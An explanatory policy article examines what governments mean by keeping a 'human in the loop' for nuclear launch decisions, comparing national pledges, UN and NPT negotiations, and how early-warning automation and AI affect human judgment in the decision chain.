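# What "human in the loop" means for nuclear launch decisions

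## The phrase, and the chain of decisions it is applied to

"Human in the loop" means that an automated process cannot continue until a person acts or approves. In nuclear policy, it has become shorthand for a promise that people, not computers, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists statements of this kind from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea. The wording varies, and *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that governments have yet to define which actions a human must oversee.

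That omission allows two quite different promises. A nuclear decision comes at the end of a long process in which officers interpret sensor data and planners prepare possible responses. A government may mean only that a person gives the final order, or it may mean that people also judge the warning and the options behind that order. Machines could take over nearly all of the preparatory work without breaking the first promise.

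### From control engineering to weapons policy

The "loop" in "human in the loop" was originally a feedback loop. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a setting, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. Engineers call the loop closed because the result of each action returns as information for the next. Some closed loops run unaided, while others need a person for one of the steps, like the helmsman who watches a compass and corrects the wheel. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds the phrase in M. J. Pedelty's 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA. Pedelty sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without.

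Writers on weapons later added a third position. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a joint report with a Harvard law clinic, classified robotic weapons by the part a person plays in their use. A weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and uses force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, the weapon does both by itself, but an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it needs no human input. The report also counted some on-the-loop weapons as effectively out of the loop, because the human supervision was too limited to matter.

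In 2020, General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who then led the command that watches for missile attack on North America, told a Senate committee that some systems had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop so that decisions could keep up with events. He said machines would do what they could and identify the points at which people had to decide on moral grounds. The senator had asked about military decision chains in general, so the answer is not evidence of a plan for nuclear launch. It does show that a senior officer was willing to change the human's place in the loop to gain speed.

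DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Defense Department to drop the phrase, and two of his objections bear on nuclear weapons. One is that whether a human is in the loop depends on where the observer draws it. In a car with adaptive cruise control, the driver is in the loop if it includes steering and the choice to switch the system on, but only on the loop if it covers just speed and distance. Similarly, a nuclear loop that runs from satellite to missile has a president in it, while a loop around the warning software may have nobody in it.

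His other objection is that the phrase sets no minimum for what the human does. It covers both someone who understands the situation and someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on. For example, the US Army's C-RAM gun system detects and shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target, but has so little time that a former operator described the job as just pressing the button that gives authorization.

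*Principles into Practice*, a text on military AI ethics, uses a stricter definition: a system is human-in-the-loop only if it requires human input at every stage. A nuclear system that assessed warnings by itself would not meet that definition even if a president gave the launch order, though it would meet the 2012 Human Rights Watch definition, which requires only a human command.

### What the American directive contains

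The central requirement of the US Defense Department's directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), is that weapon systems be designed to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive does not define "human in the loop", although accounts of the subject often credit it with an official definition. The words "loop" and "nuclear" do not appear in it.

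The directive does define categories of weapon. An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. A human-supervised autonomous system is an autonomous system whose operators can step in and stop an engagement. A semi-autonomous system is intended to engage only targets that a human operator has selected.

The loop labels came from outside the directive. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) matched the organization's terms to the department's, pairing "in the loop" with "semi-autonomous" and "on the loop" with "human-supervised." Yet the review also credited the directive with a "basic requirement" that a human be "in the loop" for lethal force. The Arms Control Association still attributes a 2012 definition of "in the loop" to the department, but the definition's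 wording does not appear in the directive. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, gives the loop terms as other names for the official categories. This is a fair translation, but it misleads readers who take it for a rule, because the directive's word "appropriate" does not set a particular degree of human involvement. The primer quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" flexible and rejects any single level of judgment for every context.

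The department's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon lets the machine find, track and identify potential targets, rank the selected ones and time the shot, provided that a human decides which targets to select. Commentators equate this category with a human in the loop, but it permits a great deal of automation before the human choice.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive reissued that January, keeps the language of appropriate judgment and expressly excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so it presumably does not cover software that interprets radar data or ranks strike plans. According to Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024), the only mention of a human in the loop in the department's strategy and policy was in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of American nuclear policy. The department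 had thus used the phrase for nuclear weapons without a ready definition of it.

### Command, control and the decision chain

Military doctrine has its own names for the process to which the promise applies. Nuclear command and control, or NC2, is the exercise of authority over nuclear weapons, from planning and monitoring to decision and order. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the means of exercising it: people, procedures, sensors, computers and links. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, complains that people often run the two together. The retired US Air Force general sets out the five functions that American doctrine assigns to NC2:

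- Force management: assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying the nuclear forces.
- Planning: writing and revising the plans for using them.
- Situation monitoring: collecting, assessing and passing on information about forces, possible targets and events in the world.
- Decision-making: assessment, review and consultation on whether to use nuclear weapons.
- Force direction: carrying out decisions to execute or terminate an attack, or to destroy or disable weapons.

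Decision-making in this list includes assessment and consultation as well as one person's final yes or no. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, cite estimates that American nuclear command and control uses more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, many of which also serve conventional forces.

The five functions go on all the time, most of them in peacetime. A decision chain is the path one decision takes through them, in six stages: warning, assessment, options, decision, order and execution. The American chain, starting from an apparent missile attack, runs roughly as follows.

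Warning begins with satellites, ground radars and airborne detectors. Computers turn the raw signals into possible missile tracks, and crews alert command centers. Officers there make the attack assessment, judging whether the warning is real and, if so, how large the attack is and what its targets are. They send this assessment to senior commanders and the president. Advisers present it along with the options, a set of strike plans that military planners prepared well before the crisis. The president then chooses a strike or decides to do nothing. If the president orders a strike, command staff confirm that the order is authentic and transmit it in coded form. Missile, submarine and bomber crews then check the message and release the weapons.

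A real crisis may not follow this sequence. Saltini and colleagues describe warning, decision support and targeting as a continuous cycle, in which a newly detected launch can change the order of targets while the assessment is still under way. A decision to use nuclear weapons can also begin without a missile warning. Shanahan notes that a leader considering first use in a worsening war might have days or weeks to decide, compared with minutes for a launch on warning. Intelligence reports would then replace radar tracks, but a person or a machine must still interpret them.

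### Where automation can enter

Human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, has a more precise way to describe automation. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. They divided the work into four stages: information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation. Each stage can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, so the framework describes a system with four settings instead of the single label "human in the loop". Parasuraman and colleagues also stressed that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. An officer who used to interpret radar returns may instead have to check a program's interpretation, which is a different skill.

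The stages fit the nuclear chain fairly well. Warning is information acquisition, assessment is information analysis, and order and execution are both action implementation. Decision selection fits less neatly because it covers two steps of the chain: someone puts together the alternatives, and then a leader picks among them.

Two imagined systems show why this matters. Both belong to the same country, with the same laws, codes and missile crews.

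| Stage of the chain | Stage of automation | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Information acquisition | Crews watch the sensor displays and report what they see | Software scans every sensor and raises the alert |
| Assessment | Information analysis | Officers compare reports and judge whether the attack is real | Software combines the data and issues a probability of attack |
| Options | Decision selection: preparing alternatives | Planners and advisers draw up responses and argue over them | Software ranks the strike plans and recommends one |
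| Decision | Decision selection: choosing | The president chooses | The president chooses |
| Order | Action implementation | Staff authenticate and send the order | Staff authenticate and send the order |
| Execution | Action implementation | Crews verify the order and launch | Crews verify the order and launch |

No weapon leaves either system without the president's order. Launch authority, the legal and practical power to order nuclear use, is identical in both, and a pledge that only a human may authorize a launch holds equally for both. The difference lies in upstream judgment: human judgment over the warning, assessment and options that reach the person with launch authority. System A has a good deal of it. In System B the president can still refuse, but a program has supplied the grounds for refusing or agreeing, and nobody along the way has had to be convinced that the attack was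 real. (DiNapoli uses "upstream" differently, for the people who design and test a system before anyone operates it.)

System B is not necessarily more dangerous than System A. No president reads raw sensor data, and even in System A, computers filter the signals before a crew sees them. Tired officers also misjudge things. Saltini and colleagues expect AI that combines data from many sensors to reduce false alarms and speed up the confirmation of threats, and Su and colleagues concede that faster processing might give leaders more time. But Shanahan argues that errors can spread between connected systems, and that leaders may not know that software has shaped their view of events. He also worries about intelligence tools and conventional sensors outside NC3, whose output can influence a nuclear recommendation without anyone labeling it as machine-made. Launch authority is the same in both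 systems, so it cannot settle this dispute.

It is unclear how close any real state is to System B. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or formal decision procedures, though he thought its use in neighboring systems was almost certain. Two months earlier, Saltini and colleagues had judged it highly likely that integration was already under way in the United States. Some of their evidence is weak, because the agreements between AI companies and the nuclear weapons laboratories concern research and testing, not command systems. Their better evidence is the 2025 testimony of General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who called AI central to modernizing NC3 and said that human judgment would remain the final authority. His statement about human judgment concerns launch authority and is compatible with either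 column of the table.

In an exchange over the evidence for models like the four-stage one, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with a critic that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex working systems. The four-stage model can be used to identify where a nuclear decision chain is automated, but finding out whether an officer beside the machine is still exercising judgment requires observation.

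Launch authority differs from one state to another. Saltini and colleagues describe the American and Russian systems as vast networks under a single decision-maker. India's Nuclear Command Authority has two tiers, a Political Council under the prime minister and an Executive Council that supports it. Pakistan's National Command Authority is also a collective body under its prime minister. The meaning of NC3 differs too. In China, according to Su and colleagues, the term refers mainly to the software and applications of command systems, which is much narrower than the American infrastructure. Most of the public detail about how a nuclear order comes about concerns the American system and is an unreliable guide to what happens in Moscow, Beijing or Islamabad.

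## What governments have promised, word by word

The national pledges differ mainly in how much of the decision chain they cover. The widest come from the three Western nuclear powers, France, the United Kingdom and the United States. In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), they promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. They wrote the paper for that year's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the agreement meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Read literally, the pledge covers the whole chain, because "informing" a decision includes the warning, the assessment and the options, and "executing" it includes the order and the launch.

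The paper does not mention AI. The three governments described their commitment as long-standing policy, so it presumably applies to an old radar computer as well as a neural network. In the same list, they said they have procedures to give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action" in a crisis. This is relevant to the pledge on human control because leaders have little control over a decision if they have no time to consider it.

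The Biden administration used similar language in its Nuclear Posture Review, published that October. It promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions, including a decision to stop using nuclear weapons. In 2021 a commission on AI and national security had made a narrower recommendation, that the United States affirm that only human beings can authorize nuclear use. In *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk podcast discussion, the former US official Chris McGuire recalls proposing a pledge on nuclear decision-making at the White House that year. Defense officials found the idea odd, and McGuire thinks it got into the review almost because they had more pressing things to argue about.

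McGuire still describes the pledge in terms of the president's decision. He calls a ban on AI in NC3 "profoundly wrong", expects AI to be used throughout the system, and says that pressing the button must stay with the president. The review's text allows AI in early warning but requires a person in the loop there too, a requirement that McGuire's description leaves out.

Britain had already promised separately, in its defense AI strategy of June 2022, to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever use it made of AI in its strategic systems. The word "political" means that elected leaders must be in charge, but it doesn't specify what those leaders must know or who must have checked that information.

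The statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2024 is much narrower. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", which is one of the six stages. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control on Biden's National Security Council, says in the same podcast that the United States worked for a couple of years to get the statement. He would not call it an agreement, because the two governments only included the same sentence in their accounts of a meeting. Shanahan calls it a nonbinding agreement.

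In section 1638 of the defense act for fiscal 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions in execution" of a president's decisions on nuclear use. Vaddi takes this to require more than a president giving an order. If a president delegated some decisions to a regional commander, that commander would also have to be in the loop. He therefore thinks Congress went further than the posture review. That is true of execution at most, because he says Congress also encouraged the use of AI in decision support, such as combining sensor data and intelligence.

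The remaining pledges, as the Arms Control Association quotes them, are looser:

- China, in a white paper of November 2025, called it essential that "human beings take the ultimate responsibility" and that relevant weapons systems stay under human control, to prevent unauthorized actions.
- India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control."
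- Pakistan supports the principle of "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. This is support for a principle that others have adopted, and not quite a statement of what Pakistan itself will do.
- Russia, in its national report to the 2026 NPT conference, said that human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the top leadership.

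In the US report for that conference, the Trump administration said it would keep a human in the loop, in all cases, "for informing and executing the President's decisions". The 2022 version required a human at each critical action. A lawyer could argue that the 2026 version, which drops the phrase "all actions critical to", requires only that some human take part in informing the president. The change may be no more than tidier drafting, and the Arms Control Association treats the new sentence as a reaffirmation.

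North Korea has made no known pledge. Nor has Israel, which does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons.

### One case, run through the pledges

Suppose software filters the signals from a country's sensors and passes on only what it rates as a probable attack. The software then drafts three strike options. No officer reviews the alert or the options before they reach the president, who picks one. Command staff authenticate the order and crews carry it out by hand, as they would today. The table applies each pledge to this arrangement, as if the country had made that pledge.

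| Pledge | Words that decide the case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| French, British and American paper, 2022 | Human control and involvement in "informing" | Breached |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing" | Breached |
| US national report, 2026 | Human in the loop "for informing" | Unclear, probably breached |
| British AI strategy, 2022 | "Human political control" | Satisfied |
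| Biden and Xi, 2024 | "The decision to use" | Satisfied |
| Section 1638 | "Positive human actions in execution" | Satisfied |
| Chinese white paper, 2025 | "Ultimate responsibility" | Satisfied |
| Indian statement, 2026 | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Probably satisfied |
| Pakistani position | "Meaningful" control over employment decisions | Unclear |
| Russian national report, 2026 | "Decisive role" | Unclear |

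Both breaches depend on the word "informing". Choosing which signals a president hears about and which three responses to offer are plainly actions critical to informing the president, and no human does either in this arrangement. A government defending the system would have to argue that "involvement" includes the engineers who built and tested the software, or that the filtering is not "critical". The paper defines neither word. The posture review is harder to get around because it calls for a human in the loop, and nobody here has to approve the alert or the options.

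The result for India depends on what the plural "decisions" covers. The president's choice is enough if the word means only decisions to use nuclear weapons, but not if it includes the decision that a warning is real, because the software made that one. Pakistan's "meaningful" could rule out a choice among three options that nobody has examined, but Pakistan has not said what the word requires. For Russia, a president who picks the strike has arguably played the decisive role, unless the software's alert left only one reasonable answer.

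China's pledge is easy to satisfy because being responsible for a strike is different from controlling it. The president would be responsible for the strike even if the information behind it was poor. The clause about weapons systems adds little here, since a program that filters warnings is not obviously a weapons system, and no one has acted without authority.

The United States and Britain each appear on both sides of the table. An American official could cite the statement with Xi to defend this system, a critic could cite the posture review to attack it, and both would be quoting US policy accurately.

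Both clear breaches would disappear if the case were changed so that an officer sat between the software and the president and had to approve every alert and every option. A human would then be in the loop for informing the decision as well as executing it. On the wording alone, it makes no difference whether the officer reviews the evidence for ten minutes or just presses a button after two seconds.

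Vaddi imagines a future war in which a president approves one overall option and autonomous weapons already in the region then find and strike the targets themselves. He stresses that no American nuclear delivery system works this way. Such a plan would fit the Biden-Xi statement, because a human decided to use nuclear weapons. But it would seem to violate section 1638 and the promises about "executing", because no person acts between the president's approval and each strike.

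McGuire would not let AI decide on the first use of nuclear weapons. Once they are flying, he says, "all bets are off", and AI might even end up making some decisions to use more of them. The posture review's promise, by contrast, applies "in all cases". The statement with Xi mentions only "the decision", which could mean the first decision or every decision.

### What happened to the words in negotiation

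The United States tried early on to make the broad wording a common standard. Its draft of the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary principles issued in 2023, included the sentence about informing and executing as a best practice for governments. Shanahan points out that the published declaration does not mention nuclear weapons.

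The sentence reappeared in September 2024 at REAIM, a summit in South Korea on responsible military AI. The summit's *Blueprint for Action*, also voluntary, calls it "especially crucial" to maintain human control and involvement in the same range of actions. The Arms Control Association lists the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan among the endorsers, but not China, Russia or India.

Mexico brought a draft resolution on the subject to the United Nations in 2025. Its delegate told the disarmament committee that the resolution would cost nothing and create no new mechanism (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025). The committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025). The full Assembly adopted it on December 1 by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions.

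In that resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. It also urged the nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to explain how they put this into practice. In the preamble, member states also expressed concern about distorted decision-making, shorter response times and misleading AI outputs.

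The demand applies to the systems themselves, including those that produce warnings, so the unreviewed software in the test case would probably fail it. But a technician who watches the software run and can switch it off could satisfy the requirement for "oversight". That is a human on the loop, which is less than the Western governments promised in 2022.

No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea among the nine states that voted against it. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore.

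The votes of the three Western powers are puzzling because they had already promised much of what the Assembly demanded. American and Russian delegates gave reasons for opposing a separate resolution on military AI in general. The Americans warned of a "global governance regime" for the technology, and the Russians, in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), objected to exaggerating its risks. Those arguments may also explain their votes on the nuclear text, but they cannot easily explain the votes of France and Britain, which neither opposed the general resolution nor abstained on it. More likely they objected to something specific to the nuclear text. The Assembly called total elimination the only absolute guarantee against nuclear use and asked for published doctrine, and nuclear powers have reason to dislike both. If so, the vote suggests that they want to define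 human control themselves, and it is poor evidence that they have abandoned it.

The Assembly also put the subject on the agenda of its 2026 session. Before that session opened, the parties to the NPT met in New York from late April to May 22, 2026, for their five-yearly review. The first draft of their outcome document referred to maintaining human control over nuclear weapons. The fourth revision no longer included that reference, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), although diplomats had expanded the passage on discussing the risks and benefits of emerging technologies.

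Rauf (2026), in *The Bomb Wins Again*, says that Russia alone opposed the language on AI in nuclear command and control. This is one man's account, but his article is openly angry at all the nuclear powers, so he is less likely to have singled out Russia to spare the others. The opposition he describes seems at odds with Russia's own report to the same conference, which claims that human judgment is decisive. Apparently Russia was willing to describe its own practice but did not want a joint text to do so.

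The conference ended without an agreed document, though not because of AI. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, trace the collapse mainly to a dispute between the United States and Iran over a sentence on Iran's nuclear program. They also report that the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states worked together to cut specific commitments on their arsenals from the draft. Even if the conference had adopted a final text, that text would have contained no promise of human control.

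### What a loose promise is worth

One argument for the pledges is that rivals would not have signed anything tighter. McGuire notes that China rarely says anything about nuclear policy, and Vaddi describes how each country is bringing AI into its military as a well-kept secret. A pledge that covers only the launch decision lets both governments rule out a machine that launches by itself, and neither has to discuss its warning systems. Shanahan thinks the consensus on launch has drawn attention away from everything before it, but still counts automated launch among the gravest risks and considers it relatively easy to prohibit.

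The American pledge has also survived a change of administration. The new administration reversed much of its predecessor's policy but repeated the pledge in 2026 with only small changes. The UN General Assembly quoted the Biden-Xi sentence in a resolution and urged other states to make similar declarations. India issued its statement two months later, though there is no evidence that the resolution prompted it. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) argues that the resolution, though contested, gives states a platform for further talks. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), a commentary from an Indian think tank, is less positive and calls the resolution a cautious move limited by rivalry and uneven commitments.

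One objection to the shared phrase is that it makes governments seem to agree more than they do. Vaddi sees advantages in software that recommends strike options and shows a president which targets are already destroyed. Many states that voted for the resolution would expect the same software to cause the distorted decision-making they had warned about. Both could sincerely say they favor human control. The Arms Control Association finds no active talks among the major nuclear powers about putting the principle into practice.

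Shanahan warns that merely believing a rival is handing nuclear functions to AI could be destabilizing. In a crisis, a pledge that almost any system satisfies does little to reduce that suspicion, even when the government that made it is telling the truth.

The promises also differ in how much each state gives up by making them. McGuire argues that the United States would gain very little by automating the president's decision, because it trusts its forces to carry out an order and has planned for the loss of its leaders. It therefore gives up little by promising not to. He thinks Russia has more reason to automate, since it trusts its people less, and he cites the Soviet-built "dead hand" system for retaliating after a strike on the leadership. A firm Russian promise would therefore mean more, but Russia's wording is among the loosest.

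"Informing" may be the hardest word for Washington, London and Paris to honor, because keeping a person in the loop as AI informs a decision could mean giving up some of the speed they want AI for. All three have accepted the word, and Pakistan joined them at REAIM. None of the Chinese or Russian statements collected by the Arms Control Association contains it.

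## Warning and assessment: what people add to what sensors report

The first steps in a nuclear decision are detecting an apparent attack and judging whether it is real. In the American system, machines do most of the detecting, then several people in turn judge whether the attack is real, each adding something the sensors cannot supply.

### From heat and echoes to an attack assessment

Infrared satellites usually give the first sign of a missile launch, because they can detect the heat of a rocket engine from orbit. The US Space Force has retired the last two satellites of the Defense Support Program, a series that dates from the 1970s (Albon, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, 2026). It still has a later series, the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), and is preparing to field newer satellites.

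These satellites can lose a missile once its engine burns out. Ground radars send out radio waves and time the echoes, so they can follow the missile after that point, but only while it is above their horizon. Aircraft with radars can fill gaps in the coverage.

Computers process all these signals. Saltini and colleagues describe software that searches the data for signs of a missile, such as a strong heat signature or a ballistic path, and raises an alert when a reading passes a preset threshold. Another system, Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment, combines the feeds and characterizes the threat.

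An operator on a warning crew is the first to judge the alert. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) follows a fictional operator at a Space Force base in Colorado, who compares each alarm with the sensor's settings and raw data to check whether the equipment is working and whether the signal looks like a missile. The operator has less than two minutes to report. The story draws on open sources, but it is fiction, so the two-minute figure is only a rough guide.

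Officers at higher headquarters then compare reports from different sensors. One such headquarters is the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run together. Its commander told the Senate that NORAD provides both governments with "integrated tactical warning and attack assessment" (*Statement of General Gregory M. Guillot*, 2026). The assessment includes a level of confidence. According to Falcone and colleagues, "medium or high confidence" is enough to alert the White House, and the president and advisers then meet in an emergency conference. Falcone and colleagues give no percentages for these levels, and two officers could mean different things by "high confidence."

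Earlier conferences bring in senior officers step by step. In the procedure that Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater described in a 1980 report on false alerts, duty officers first conferred about what their displays showed. If the threat still looked possible, a second conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and a third would have brought in the president. Current practice may differ, but the principle is that each conference gives somebody who did not raise the alarm a chance to doubt it.

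The crew judges whether there is a missile, and senior officers then judge whether it is an attack. That second judgment is about intentions, since a missile in flight could also be a test, a satellite launch or an accident. Radar can show where the missile is heading, but no sensor can show whether a government meant to send it there. Officers also need to know whether the other side has been moving its forces, how bad relations are, and whether the apparent attack makes military sense. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov doubted an alarm in 1983 partly because it showed only five missiles, as Messmer recounts in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025).

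Saltini and colleagues mention no step in the alert procedure that requires anyone to make this political judgment. Senior people seem to make it informally, based on what they already know when they join the conference.

### Two sensors, two kinds of physics

Dual phenomenology is the rule that an attack warning needs confirmation from two types of sensor that work on different physical principles. In the United States, according to Saltini and colleagues, an alert requires detection by at least two independent sensor systems, so radar or aircraft data must back up a satellite's report. The sensors use different physics because the same accident is then unlikely to cause a false alarm in both. Sunlight on clouds can look like a rocket engine to an infrared sensor, as it did in the Soviet false alarm of 1983, but it does not return a radar echo. Space debris does return an echo, but it has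 no burning engine for an infrared sensor to detect.

The rule delays confirmation, since the radars can't detect a missile until it comes over the horizon. It also works only if missiles fly where the radars are pointing. Guillot warned the senators that Russia plans to give its Sarmat missile a partial-orbit capability, which would let it approach from the south and evade the older warning radars. Satellites might then be the only sensors to report, and a real attack would look much like a satellite fault. The Space Force plans many more satellites in lower orbits, which should track missiles for longer. But those satellites also rely on infrared, so they wouldn't confirm an attack by a different physical method.

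### What an alarm is worth

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much the second sensor and the political judgment matter. The numbers below are illustrative, because people outside the system don't know the real ones, and even insiders don't know some of them.

Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million. The warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives one false alarm every 100,000 days. In a million days, or about 2,700 years, there would be one attack, which the system would almost certainly detect, and ten false alarms. When an alarm sounds, the probability of a real attack is therefore only about one in eleven:

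P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.00001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.09

This is an extremely good warning system, and 91% of its alarms are false, because attacks are even rarer than its mistakes.

If the same alarm comes during a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack that day is 1%, the probability that the alarm is real becomes about 99.9%. The difference comes entirely from the starting estimate, which statisticians call the prior. People have to supply it from their reading of the political situation, because no country has ever launched a nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed state and there is no record to calculate it from. An adviser who put the day's risk at one in 10,000 would conclude from the same alarm that the probability of a real attack was 91%, which leaves a one-in-eleven chance that retaliation would be a response to a false alarm.

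The crisis figure also depends on false alarms staying as rare as they are in peacetime. They may become more common when forces are moving and crews are watching for anything unusual. If they became a thousand times more common, the probability would drop to 50%.

In the example, an alarm is 99,000 times more likely on a day with an attack than on a day without one (0.99 divided by 0.00001). If a second sensor is just as good and its errors are independent of the first's, alarms from both multiply the odds of an attack by 99,000 twice, which is enough to overcome even the calm-day prior of one in a million.

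| Situation | Chance that the alarm is a real attack |
|---|---|
| Calm day, one sensor | 9% |
| Crisis, one sensor | 99.9% |
| Crisis, one sensor, false alarms 1,000 times as common | 50% |
| Calm day, two sensors with independent errors | 99.99% |
| Calm day, two sensors, one false alarm in 100 has a shared cause | 91% |
| Calm day, two sensors that always err together | 9% |

If the same software processes both sensors' data and makes them err together, the second alarm adds no information, and the figure falls back to 9%. Real systems are unlikely to be that bad, but even if only one false alarm in a hundred has a common cause, the chance that a double alarm is false rises from one in 10,000 to about one in eleven.

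### When one program reads both sensors

The Space Force is replacing the ground system for its warning satellites with a new one, FORGE. Sodders explains in *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, an article for the command in charge of the project, that FORGE will bring together data that older systems kept apart. It already processes SBIRS data, and by early 2027 it should support the squadron that keeps the round-the-clock missile watch. Later it will also take in early-warning radar data. Colonel Stevie Medeiros, who manages the ground systems, says this will make it possible to match a satellite detection with a radar track.

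Matching is useful because a satellite alarm with no radar track to support it is suspicious. But a coding error in a shared system, or an intruder, could affect both reports at once. Sodders does not mention AI, and the problem can arise without it. The main question is whether the crews can still see what each sensor reported before the program combined the reports.

Machine learning can link the errors in ways that are harder to notice. Missile launches are rare, so Falcone and colleagues expect developers to train warning software on simulations built from intelligence about foreign missiles. Even if the satellites and the radars had separate programs with no code in common, a mistake in that intelligence could lead both programs to misread the same unfamiliar missile. A single program that reads both sensors might also learn that a faint radar echo is usually a missile when a satellite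 has just reported one. It would then treat the echo as confirmation of the satellite's report, although the echo alone was weak evidence.

AI that combines sensor data should assess each sensor's data independently and show the separate results. An officer needs to know whether a combined score of 99% came from two sensors that agree or from one sensor and a program that assigned high confidence to its data.

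A program might combine intelligence reports with sensor readings into a single probability of attack, and an adviser could then count the political information twice. Suppose an ambiguous sensor reading is 100 times more likely in an attack than without one. After that reading, the probability of attack would be one in 10,000 on the calm day in the example and about 50% in the crisis. An adviser who took the 50% as the sensor evidence alone might raise it because of the crisis, which the program had already included.

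It is hard to test how good such a program is. One that always answered "no attack" would be right on 999,999 days out of a million, so overall accuracy means little. To show with 95% confidence that a system gives no more than one false alarm in 100,000 days, engineers would have to run it for about 300,000 days, or 820 years, without one. Replaying old recordings would be faster, but those from infrared warning satellites can go back no further than the 1970s. The detection rate is even harder to measure, because there are no recordings of a nuclear missile attack. Messmer adds that a system trained on other kinds of crisis could misread signals in a nuclear one.

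### How far AI has already entered

AI could enter this process at several points. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, mentions vetting possible launches before anyone informs the leadership, finding launch preparations in satellite images, and distinguishing between types of attack. She and two co-authors later added telling real warheads from decoys.

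Whether AI does any of this today depends partly on what counts as AI. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, summarized a workshop with 30 participants in *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). The summary reports a broad understanding that AI is already in parts of the system, mainly early warning and signal processing. It specifies that this is "classic AI", which follows programmed rules, for example to fuse data from several command centers. According to the summary, the United States is probably exploring the use of machine learning.

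This conflicts less than it seems to with Shanahan's view. A few months later, he saw no evidence of plans to put AI directly into NC3, but he was presumably thinking of newer systems that learn from data. Saltini points out that NC3 has contained rule-based AI since the Cold War. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) likewise treats automation and AI as having been integral to nuclear weapons systems for decades.

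Even so, his claim about intentions is hard to defend. In the same article he quotes General Cotton's testimony that Strategic Command "will use AI/ML to enable and accelerate decision-making." Major General Ty Neuman, of the Air Force command that runs the bombers and land-based missiles, was more direct. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports that he said at a conference that year that AI has to be part of the next generation of NC3. That is a stated intention about NC3 itself, although neither general announced a specific program for missile warning.

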